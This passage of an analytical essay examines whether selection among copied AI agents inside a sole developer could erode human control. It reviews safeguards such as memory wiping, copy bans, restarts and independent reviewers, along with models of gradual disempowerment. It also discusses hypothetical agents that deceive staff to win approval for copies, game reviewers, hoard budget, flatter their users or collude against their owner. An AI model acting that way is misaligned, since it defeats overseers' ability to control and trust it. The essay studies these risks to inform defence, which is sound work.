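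Discarding memory doesn't have to be perfect, because a habit dies out if enough successors lose it to outweigh its copying advantage. But memory files are only one way for habits to pass to successors. Cadotte distinguishes suppression, which limits how far a lineage grows, from closure, which covers every route by which descendants can arise, inherit traits and reproduce. A company that wiped memory files but kept shared notes, skill libraries and training transcripts would have suppression without closure.

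Inconsistent checking can be worse than a fixed rule. Cadotte gives an example of two sets of rules, each of which drives a population extinct on its own, but which double it every generation when they alternate. Something similar could happen if agents can carry a habit in either their memory or their prompt, and each carrier passes it to two successors in the other form. If staff remove the affected prompts every week, or the affected memories every week, the habit is gone within two weeks. But if they check prompts one week and memories the next, they may miss every carrier, and the number of carriers would then double each week.

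Keeping the agents that judge a unit from benefiting from its success is like keeping a body's ordinary cells from reproducing. If a reviewing agent's budget grows with the revenue of the unit it reviews, the unit can gain successors by pleasing the reviewer. Giving the reviewer a separate budget prevents this. Lo and Zhao's display agents can still succeed, because they only have to fit the reviewer's habits. Reviewers built on the same model as the agents they review may also miss the same faults those agents miss.

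The reviewers also need watching. *The evolution of competition and policing* models families whose members vary in both competitiveness and policing. Extreme competitors could persist alongside effective police, and the most competitive types were as likely to be police as not. So an agent's good work as a reviewer is no evidence that it won't grab resources itself. To check the reviewers, people could grade a random sample of work without seeing the reviewers' verdicts, then look for a widening gap between their grades and those verdicts.

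Team rewards, which helped Muir's hens, also work on bacteria. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment with 60 mixed populations of red and green bacteria that differed only in a fluorescent protein. The green cells grew faster. Every two days, the researchers discarded half of the populations and started two new ones from each survivor, using samples of about 100 cells. Green had taken over completely after 35 rounds when they chose the survivors at random, but both colours persisted when they kept the populations closest to an even mix.

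The green cells still had a growth advantage, so the researchers had to keep selecting whole populations to hold it in check. A company that stopped comparing teams could expect agents with a similar advantage over their teammates to spread. Selecting teams also shifts competition from individual agents to teams. If the company copies the teams with the best scores, it may favour teams whose members cover up one another's mistakes.

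A ban on lasting copies would still let agents start subagents that expire when a task ends. Removing the copies that break the ban isn't enough while authorised agents keep producing them, and a formula from Cadotte separates the two effects. Let $U_t$ be the number of unauthorised copies in generation $t$, let $F_t$ be the number of new ones that authorised agents produce, and let each unauthorised copy leave $b$ successors on average, where $b$ is less than 1. The total over all generations is

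$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} U_t = \frac{U_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} F_t}{1-b}.$$

If authorised agents produce 100 such copies a week and $b$ is 0.5, the unauthorised population settles at 200. Perfect removal after one week would make $b$ zero, but 100 copies would still exist at any time. Cutting production to 10 a week would leave 20, even if removal did not improve.

### Whether control has to be complete

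According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry demand complete control because they expect anything less to select for agents that escape it. They would therefore not accept 20.

Their demand is stricter than it needs to be to stop any particular habit, since a habit dies out if each carrier leaves fewer than one successor on average. It makes more sense as a limit on the number of chances for something worse to appear. Cadotte cites a model by Serra (2006) in which a type that is dying out mutates into one that can grow. If each unauthorised copy had a 1 in 10,000 chance each week (an invented figure) of producing a variant that can sustain itself outside the company's control, 200 copies would have about a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one within a year, and 20 copies about a 10 per cent chance. Whatever the weekly chance, as long as it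 is above zero, the risk is zero only if there are no unauthorised copies.

A developer without rivals could come closer to complete control than any company can today. Nobody else would hold the weights, and the developer could have people approve every new copy of them, even if this took a week, because no competitor would gain from the delay. But someone could still steal the weights, and an agent might get approval by deceiving the staff. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help them replicate.

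Complete control over inherited habits looks much harder. The company would have to inspect everything that one agent writes and another reads, or stop agents from learning from one another. Much of the agents' usefulness depends on that learning.

### A single authority over evolution

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about blocking variants two decades earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines a future in which people can run as software. Some hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, or give up everything except work. They outcompete those who keep the experiences and pastimes that make life worth living, and eventually nobody is left to enjoy the wealth.

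Bostrom thinks a society could respond only by preventing the dangerous variants from arising or by changing which variants have the highest fitness. Error-correcting codes could nearly eliminate copying errors, but new variants would still arise when minds learn, grow or recombine their modules. Preventing that might require a "fossilized world" in which nobody experiments and no institution changes. Some of the dangerous types would also exist from the start. Bostrom therefore favours taxes and subsidies that make the valued types fitter than the dangerous ones, with prevention only as a supplement.

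The company could tax the budget-seeking habit by cutting the number of successors its carriers get. If the company can identify every carrier, a cut of just over 9 per cent cancels the habit's 10 per cent copying advantage. If it can identify only half, the cut has to exceed 18 per cent, and carriers that are harder to identify will then leave more successors than the rest. This remedy allows odd but harmless variants, which suits a company that wants to keep experimenting, but like the other remedies it depends on good evaluation.

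Bostrom argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could sustain such a policy. Any lesser authority that sacrificed productivity to protect what it valued would be outcompeted by others that didn't, so selection would return at a higher level. The company with a hundred thousand agents avoids this problem only because the case assumes it has no rivals.

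But Bostrom's argument requires more than a lack of rivals. The authority must be able to recognise the dangerous types and change their rewards, and it must want the right things, since a singleton could as easily be a dictatorship as a democracy. It must also prevent any internal development from overturning its rules. At the company, AI agents would do much of the enforcing, so accepting this last condition means assuming much of what the company needs to establish. Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for ruling out the bad outcome, not that it is the default.

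### Copies that accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) suggests that emulations, which are detailed software copies of human brains, might do the enforcing. An owner could save one emulation, test its loyalties with staged situations and direct inspection of its software, and then run as many copies as needed. Each copy would work for a short time and be replaced by a fresh one before its values could drift. Shulman calls a group whose members accept this a superorganism.

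A superorganism combines copying from a single parent with discarding memory, and its members accept deletion willingly. An ordinary person's emulation might try to escape deletion. Others might regard it as no worse than forgetting an evening, or accept it for a cause, as a soldier might. Shulman expects superorganisms to win in an open market because they can always restart each worker from its most productive moment. A company without rivals would not face that pressure, but it could adopt the arrangement to maintain control.

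The arrangement works only if tests reveal what the parent will do in situations that the testers didn't stage, and if copies change little before their deletion and leave nothing behind that influences their replacements. Whoever chooses the parent must also choose well. Shulman points out that identical copies could staff a whole army, bureaucracy and police force, perhaps with one copy for every resident, and enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

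AI agents satisfy some of these premises better than emulations would. They are easy to copy and may not fear death as humans do. But the premise about testing is the weakest because, as Mallen and Shlegeris argue, agents with very different motivations can get similar test scores.

### What the safeguards cost

The surest way to remove selection is to give every agent exactly one successor. The covariance between fitness and any trait is then zero, so selection no longer spreads any trait, including useful ones such as honest reporting and good code. A company could avoid some of this loss by keeping selection inside an isolated laboratory and releasing only a tested winner. Improvements would then arrive later. The delay matters less when the company has no competitor, but it would still hurt customers waiting for a better medical assistant.

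Discarding memory also gives up improvement through learning. In Lo and Zhao's model, populations that passed on what they learned adapted much faster than those that relied on selection alone. If an agent had spent a month learning the quirks of one warehouse, its replacement would have to start again. Shulman proposes letting a copy learn what a long job requires, then saving it and making further copies from that version. This preserves the knowledge but gives the company another parent version to test.

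Using more parents also changes how the agents fail. Suppose the company saves a separate parent for each of 200 kinds of job, each supplying 500 agents, and each parent independently has the same 1.1 per cent chance of a hidden bad habit. There is an 89 per cent chance that at least one group of 500 has the habit. With a single parent, there is a 1.1 per cent chance that all 100,000 agents have it. The expected number of affected agents is the same either way. But the company could probably repair a fault in one group while the others kept working, whereas if every agent had the fault, that might include the agents responsible for detecting it. With a single parent, an attacker who found a way to mislead one agent could also mislead all the rest.

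### Cooperation against the owner

Even if all the safeguards worked, they would only stop agents from competing with one another. Frank argues that members who can't compete do best by advancing their group. A cell's group is the body, and the cell usually dies when the body does. Repressing competition among cells made animals far better at acting as a unit, but it didn't make them obedient to anyone else. The company's agents also form a group, and what is good for that group isn't necessarily good for the company. For example, more computing power and less supervision could benefit all the agents while harming the company.

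Identical copies might be especially good at acting together. In the same situation, they will tend to make the same decision even if they can't communicate, and OpenAI's agents helped one another readily when they could communicate. Threats might not deter them. Shulman imagines a war in which retaliation destroys 90 per cent of a superorganism's members, and argues that the survivors would regard this as no worse than ordinary deletion and replacement. If a company switched off most of its agents, the rest might carry on.

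Boudry would question whether such agents had anything to gain by cooperating. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that a deceptive language model has no stake in the result, because nothing about its future copies depends on how well it deceives. When a company copies agents according to fallible evaluations, successful deception can affect which agents are copied, but the safeguards would greatly weaken that link. If every agent starts from the same parent and leaves nothing to later agents, selection can't gradually build a shared interest in resisting the owner. Any such aim would have to come from the parent's training or the agents' own reasoning. Suppressing selection doesn't guard against either, and Cadotte likewise treats control over reproduction and the protection of human interests as separate requirements.

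Some competition can be useful to an owner, because an agent that gains by reporting another's misconduct provides a check that a perfectly united population lacks. Diversity also helps, since agents with different parents are less likely to make the same mistake or agree to hide it. But the owner doesn't need selection to keep the agents diverse. It could maintain several lines of agents in fixed proportions, have each review the others' work, and never let the results decide how many copies a line receives. The lines would then have equal fitness, so none could spread by flattering or outmanoeuvring the rest. The owner would have to keep running its weaker lines, and the arrangement would protect it only if at least one line was willing to report the others.

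## Whether this selection could disempower people without outside rivalry

If the company's safeguards failed, most of its agents might inherit a habit of asking for too much budget. This would waste money, but people would still run the company. Several more things would have to go wrong before people lost the ability to steer the economy or the state.

### A chain of four claims

The argument that selection inside one developer could disempower people works only if four claims are all true.

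1. Agents pass harmful traits to their successors, and the developer's ways of choosing agents favour those traits.
2. The traits build up faster than the developer notices them or restarts its agents from a clean parent.
3. The developer cannot stop the process, or chooses not to.
4. The agents hold enough of the economy or the state for this to matter to people in general.

The claim that selection can favour harmful traits has the most support. Avida's organisms evolved to behave differently when they were being tested, and accuracy collapsed in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market because selection favoured short answers. But nobody has yet counted successors among a real developer's deployed agents.

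Whether harmful traits build up unnoticed depends partly on how often the company restarts its agents. In the first example, 1 per cent of agents had a trait that gave them a 10 per cent copying advantage, and they became the majority in the 49th weekly round. If the company restarted all its agents every 26 weeks, and the trait reappeared in 1 per cent of them each time, carriers would never exceed about 11 per cent. With yearly restarts, they would reach 59 per cent before each one. Restarting works even if the company doesn't know about the trait, as long as the parent doesn't have it.

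### What rivals add

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds an explicit premise to the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, which is that competing organisations will let AI systems act without direct human control because this is more efficient. Mowshowitz thinks only active coordination could prevent this, and that such coordination would be very hard to achieve. A sole developer doesn't have to coordinate with other developers.

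Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the OpenAI incident, has made a rough estimate of how much rivalry lowers a careful AI company's chance of winning with people still in control. In his example, two companies compete for a prize that only the winner keeps. Either may be up to three months ahead, and every lead is equally likely. The careful company spends a month making sure that its AI serves people's interests, which Greenblatt supposes would succeed half of the time. The delay cuts its chance of finishing first from 1/2 to 1/3, so its chance of winning with people still in control is only 1/6. Without a rival, the month of work would still succeed half of the time, and the company could then continue it for another month or year.

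| What must happen | What outside rivals add | What remains without them |
|---|---|---|
| Selection favours harmful traits | Pressure to reward finished work over good conduct | Faulty tests, ratings and budget rules |
| The traits build up unnoticed | Shorter tests and fewer restarts | Evaluation by agents that miss the same faults |
| The developer doesn't stop | Fear of losing customers or wars | Dependence, habit and leaders' short-term interests |
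| The agents hold enough power | A faster handover of work and decisions | A handover because AI is cheaper or better |

Rivalry mainly affects whether the developer stops. A company without rivals can pause, pay for slow evaluation or discard a whole lineage of agents without a competitor gaining from it.

A sole developer's customers would have no other supplier. If ten developers each handled scheduling for a tenth of a country's hospitals, one could withdraw its agents and the others might take over. A sole developer that withdrew a faulty base model would withdraw it from every hospital at once. It could therefore discard a lineage without serious disruption only if it had a replacement, such as an older model or a separate line of agents.

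### Why leaders might keep control

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that competition and cultural change would probably not disempower everyone. Davidson calls the notes very rough, but they contain the most complete sceptical case. Davidson accepts that most people could lose power once their work has no value, but doubts that the people at the top would lose power too.

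A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the states that matter most. If their AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what they want, they can consult truthful assistants far cleverer than any human adviser about where their decisions will lead. The assistants would warn these people if they were on course to be disempowered, and the people would have strong reason to prevent it. Because there are so few of them, Davidson expects them to coordinate successfully.

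Owners would also have the means to act. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If it earned wages, they might fall to the AI's running costs because more computing power is easy to make, and states could tax whatever was left. AI might produce most of a society's culture, but people with money would still choose what to watch and read.

Davidson also thinks people could respond as the problem unfolded, whereas a coup may become visible too late to stop. Millions of AI systems could be working on alignment during those years. They would either make AI steadily more trustworthy or sabotage the work, which is the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power. Davidson therefore thinks a long period of mild misalignment is unlikely, and guesses that the disempowerment of all people despite solved alignment is "10X less likely" than extreme concentration of power or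 a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Greenblatt made a similar objection to the original argument. If developers can align each AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost, powerful people can ask AI how a proposed way of running their organisation would affect their own power. They would then reject any arrangement that removed it. This requires only selfishness, not coordination or public spirit. Greenblatt worries more that some people would use AI to seize power from others.

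Most of this case is stronger with a single developer, because its leaders have even fewer people to coordinate with. Davidson also tries to make the best case for the other side, using a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival groups of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. To keep up, people have to use AI systems that give them a little of what they want and divert more than 99 per cent of resources to the systems' own ends. Most of that scenario depends on the rival companies and countries.

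One part of Davidson's scenario could happen even without outside rivalry. Davidson imagines developers that stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer flattery. The developers don't admit this even to themselves, so their own leaders lose access to truthful advice. Davidson attributes this to market competition, but a monopolist's customers might like flattery just as much.

The case also assumes that the assistants are truthful, which selection might undermine. If the company makes more copies of the advisers that its leaders rate most highly, pleasing advisers may displace honest ones, much as flattery spread among the agents that users rated. The sceptics therefore have a good answer to the claim that aligned AI would still disempower its owners, but a weaker one to the claim that AI would gradually stop being aligned. The company could protect itself by exempting its advisers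 from selection, for example by keeping a fixed number of copies of a well-tested model regardless of its ratings.

### Replies to the sceptics

In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit argues that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government uses it. The heads of large institutions often serve the institution more than they direct it. So even without an outside rival, AI aligned with a state or company might keep the institution running while its leaders approved decisions they no longer made. Aligning the AI with one leader personally would avoid this, but it would turn a republic into something close to a dictatorship.

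Another reader of Davidson's notes objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II lost his throne. Later British kings gave up most of their remaining power with those examples, and the French Revolution, in mind. The history is therefore a better analogy for a violent takeover by AI than for a gradual loss of control. This weakens Kulveit's example, since each king faced people who wanted his power and could take it. Selection inside a company might produce agents that hold on to resources, but those agents would still be far less able to take power than a parliament with an army.

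Davidson asks why leaders would not see the problem coming and change the AI's goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors replies that they might see it and accept it. A leader could agree to let an AI system take over in a hundred years in exchange for being rich and powerful until then. Rivalry would push more people into such bargains, because anyone who refused might lose to those who accepted. But a sole developer's chief executive could find the bargain attractive too, particularly if the alternative was giving up a profitable business now.

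Another reply is that political leaders regularly listen to bad advisers today. Better advice would help only leaders who wanted to hear it. Davidson concedes that AI advisers might not give enough warning of a future that was merely much worse than it could have been, as opposed to one in which everybody died. This seems the most plausible way for a developer without rivals to go wrong, since no single decision would look like giving up control.

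### How a sole developer could fail to stop

The company's staff have to leave most evaluation to other agents. Mowshowitz asks how useful human oversight is when the overseers can't make good decisions, don't understand what is happening, and may know that the organisation will replace them if they argue with the AI or slow it down. His argument is about competition, but it could equally apply to a warehouse manager in a company without rivals, because the manager's superiors want the parcels delivered and the agents are usually right.

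People may also lose the skill to judge AI because they rarely use it. Lo and Zhao model people who either keep abilities that don't depend on AI or come to rely on it. Independence costs a fraction $c_H$ of a person's offspring. But if AI fails, which happens with probability $p_H$ in each human generation, only independent people have any. Selection favours an independent share of

$$f_H^* = \min\left(1, \frac{p_H}{c_H}\right).$$

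In the model, more reliable AI leaves people less able to correct it, because fewer people stay independent and the penalty they can impose on misbehaving agents is proportional to that share. Suppose independence costs 30 per cent, and a fully independent population could cut a self-directed agent's successors by half. If following the rules reduces an agent's successors by 20 per cent, more than 40 per cent of people must stay independent for compliant agents to leave more successors than self-directed ones, even with perfect evaluators. An AI failure probability of just over 12 per cent would sustain that share. If the probability fell to 3 per cent, only 10 per cent of people would stay independent, and the largest penalty would be 5 per cent, well below the 20 per cent needed.

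Changes in birth rates would take centuries to have this effect, but in a company it could happen within years if nobody trained new reviewers. However, a company can also pay staff to keep grading work by hand, and one without rivals can afford this even when it seems pointless.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, examines how dependence affects people's leverage. If AI doesn't care about people, they remain as well off as before only while it needs what they supply or while they can impose large costs on it. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of its output that AI could still produce without people. Let $x_h$ be the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI, and $\bar{x}$ the share that sustains the human work AI relies on. Leaving aside the costs of conflict, some division of resources makes both sides better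 off than they would be without each other only if

$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h).$$

Suppose AI makes the resources people hold five times as productive. In Mohseni's model, people then need a fifth of all resources. If human work takes no more than that to sustain, such a division exists only if $\theta$, the share of its output that AI could keep without people, is below 0.8. This holds however capable the AI is in other ways.

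An off switch is another form of leverage, and a sole developer controls it. But it provides less leverage if using it would also close hospitals and stop food deliveries, because people would hesitate to use it even if it still worked.

Mohseni also considers AI variants that spread by keeping more resources. Alignment then lasts only while somebody reliably penalises misaligned variants, for example by retiring them, and faster selection ends the beneficial relationship sooner. This result does not require more than one developer. However, Mohseni assumes that people's leverage falls as AI becomes more capable, so we cannot use the model to judge whether a careful owner could preserve that leverage.

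### What could follow once control ends

Apart from the four-type model, most of Lo and Zhao's paper concerns what selection favours when people do not control copying. A lineage's agents share weights and computers, so a single failure can disable them all. People then restore some of them, and may prefer those that have helped people. Helping reduces an agent's number of successors by a fraction $c$ in normal times but makes restoration more likely after a failure. Selection can therefore favour a lineage that helps people some of the time.

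If people always identify the helpful agents correctly, and restoring them is the only reward, the share of helpful actions that selection favours is

$$f_A^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\frac{h_A}{h_H},$$

or zero if this is negative, and 1 if it is above 1. Here $p$ is the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation. The agents' ability to recover without people is $h_A$, and the help that people can give each agent is $h_H$.

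Suppose the chance of failure is 2 per cent and the loss from helping is 10 per cent. Agents that can't recover by themselves help 20 per cent of the time. If $h_A$ is a twentieth of $h_H$, the share is 15 per cent. If the number of agents then doubles while the total help available stays the same, each agent gets half as much and the share falls to 10 per cent. If the number doubles again, the share falls below 1 per cent, although neither the technology nor people's behaviour has changed. While a sole developer still has control, it can prevent this dilution by limiting the number of agents. A developer with rivals would lose business by doing so.

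Good behaviour that the company established while it had control may not last either. Suppose the company stops restricting copies and restores all agents alike after failures. If agents that help leave 5 per cent fewer copies per generation, the size of a lineage that always helps, relative to one that never does, falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value after 50 generations. That would take less than a year if agents are copied weekly, or 25 years if a generation lasts six months.

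If people still favour helpful agents, the decline is slower and therefore possibly harder to notice. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases. In each, agents helped at least 87 per cent of the time on average over the first 50 generations, but in the long run they helped 48, 38 and 20 per cent of the time. They typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to get close to those levels, or about 12 to 42 years if agents are copied weekly. A review of the first year's behaviour would therefore have been reassuring in all three cases.

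People may also stop checking whether agents are helpful. Checking takes effort, but if it keeps AI helpful, everyone benefits. In the model, when people who don't check benefit as much as those who do, selection eliminates the checkers, and AI then gains nothing by helping. If checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it.

This free-riding would spread extremely slowly if it worked only through births. If checking lowered people's growth rate by 0.05 per generation, the share of checkers would take about 44 generations, or more than a thousand years, to fall from 90 to 50 per cent. Promotion within a company could spread it much faster, because managers who skip checks have more time to meet their targets. But a sole owner benefits from all the checking and can pay a department to do it. Free-riding is therefore a greater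 threat to a society of independent users than to one developer.

Lo and Zhao also simulated a feedback between the two populations. A larger human population can restore agents more effectively, so selection favours more helpful AI, which in turn helps the human population grow. A shrinking population has the opposite effect. In the simulation, the human population keeps growing however abundant AI becomes only if agents help people at least 32 per cent of the time. By the model's formula, this requires people's ability to restore agents to be nearly six times the agents' own.

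People start below that level. Their numbers grow at first, but AI also multiplies, and its unhelpful actions then do more harm. Shared failures hold AI back and give people more time. In one run with five failures in the first human generation, AI became helpful enough in the fourth generation. In another with only one early failure, it never did, and the human population declined towards zero. People prevailed within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs.

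That figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because all the runs had the same starting point and parameters and differed only in their random failures. In a separate exercise, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from broad ranges and checked whether selection favoured enough help for people to survive. It did in 2.4 per cent of the combinations, and in 99.7 per cent when they used more favourable ranges for four features of the model. Even this exercise assumed that AI could not recover from failures without people.

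The 52 per cent figure also depends on assumptions about how AI and people behave. The model assumes that agents inherit their tendency to help but act independently of others in their lineage, and that they don't plan for their own survival. It also assumes that the AI population adjusts at once to whatever share selection favours, although Lo and Zhao's simulations suggest this could take many human generations. The model represents harm to people as slower population growth, but people could be disempowered without any fall in population.

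For a developer without rivals, the most important assumption is that people no longer control copying. The results describe what could happen if the developer failed to stop in time, but they are not evidence that it would fail. They do suggest that after such a failure, the developer could not rely on selection to keep its agents helpful.

In the model, AI that cannot recover from failures without people cannot drive the human population to zero, because its own numbers collapse as people decline. A developer that still had control could try to preserve this dependence by keeping people in charge of repairing power stations and chip factories.

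### Leaders and everyone else

The people who lose control could be the developer's leaders or everyone else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that a government can strengthen its control at its people's expense, but that several groups can also lose control at once. If the developer's leaders lost control of agents that ran much of the economy, the public would probably lose control too. For selection to cause this, every claim in the chain would have to be true.

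Everyone but the developer could lose control even without selection among its agents. A company with all the world's advanced AI could replace workers, soldiers and officials with agents that did exactly what its board wanted. Strikes would no longer stop production, and Mowshowitz expects people to also lose the ability to rebel effectively. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes similar effects, including less individual freedom of choice, whether AI concentrates power in a company or a state. One developer's monopoly on advanced AI would concentrate power in this way even if every agent were perfectly obedient.

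Mohseni finds that an elite that controls what AI depends on keeps its leverage longer than other people do. The company's board might own the computers and power supplies that its agents need, while most people have only their labour to offer. The board could then reasonably think it was still in control long after the public had lost any influence.

Some safeguards make agents less likely to escape the board's control but give the public less protection from the board. This happens if the board approves every copy and tests every agent for loyalty to itself. Outside auditors with access to lineage records could help with both problems, especially if a court could order the company to retire a lineage. The auditors might notice habits that the company's own tests missed, and they would not owe their jobs to its leaders. Giving the weights to other developers would spread power more widely,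 but it would bring back outside rivalry.
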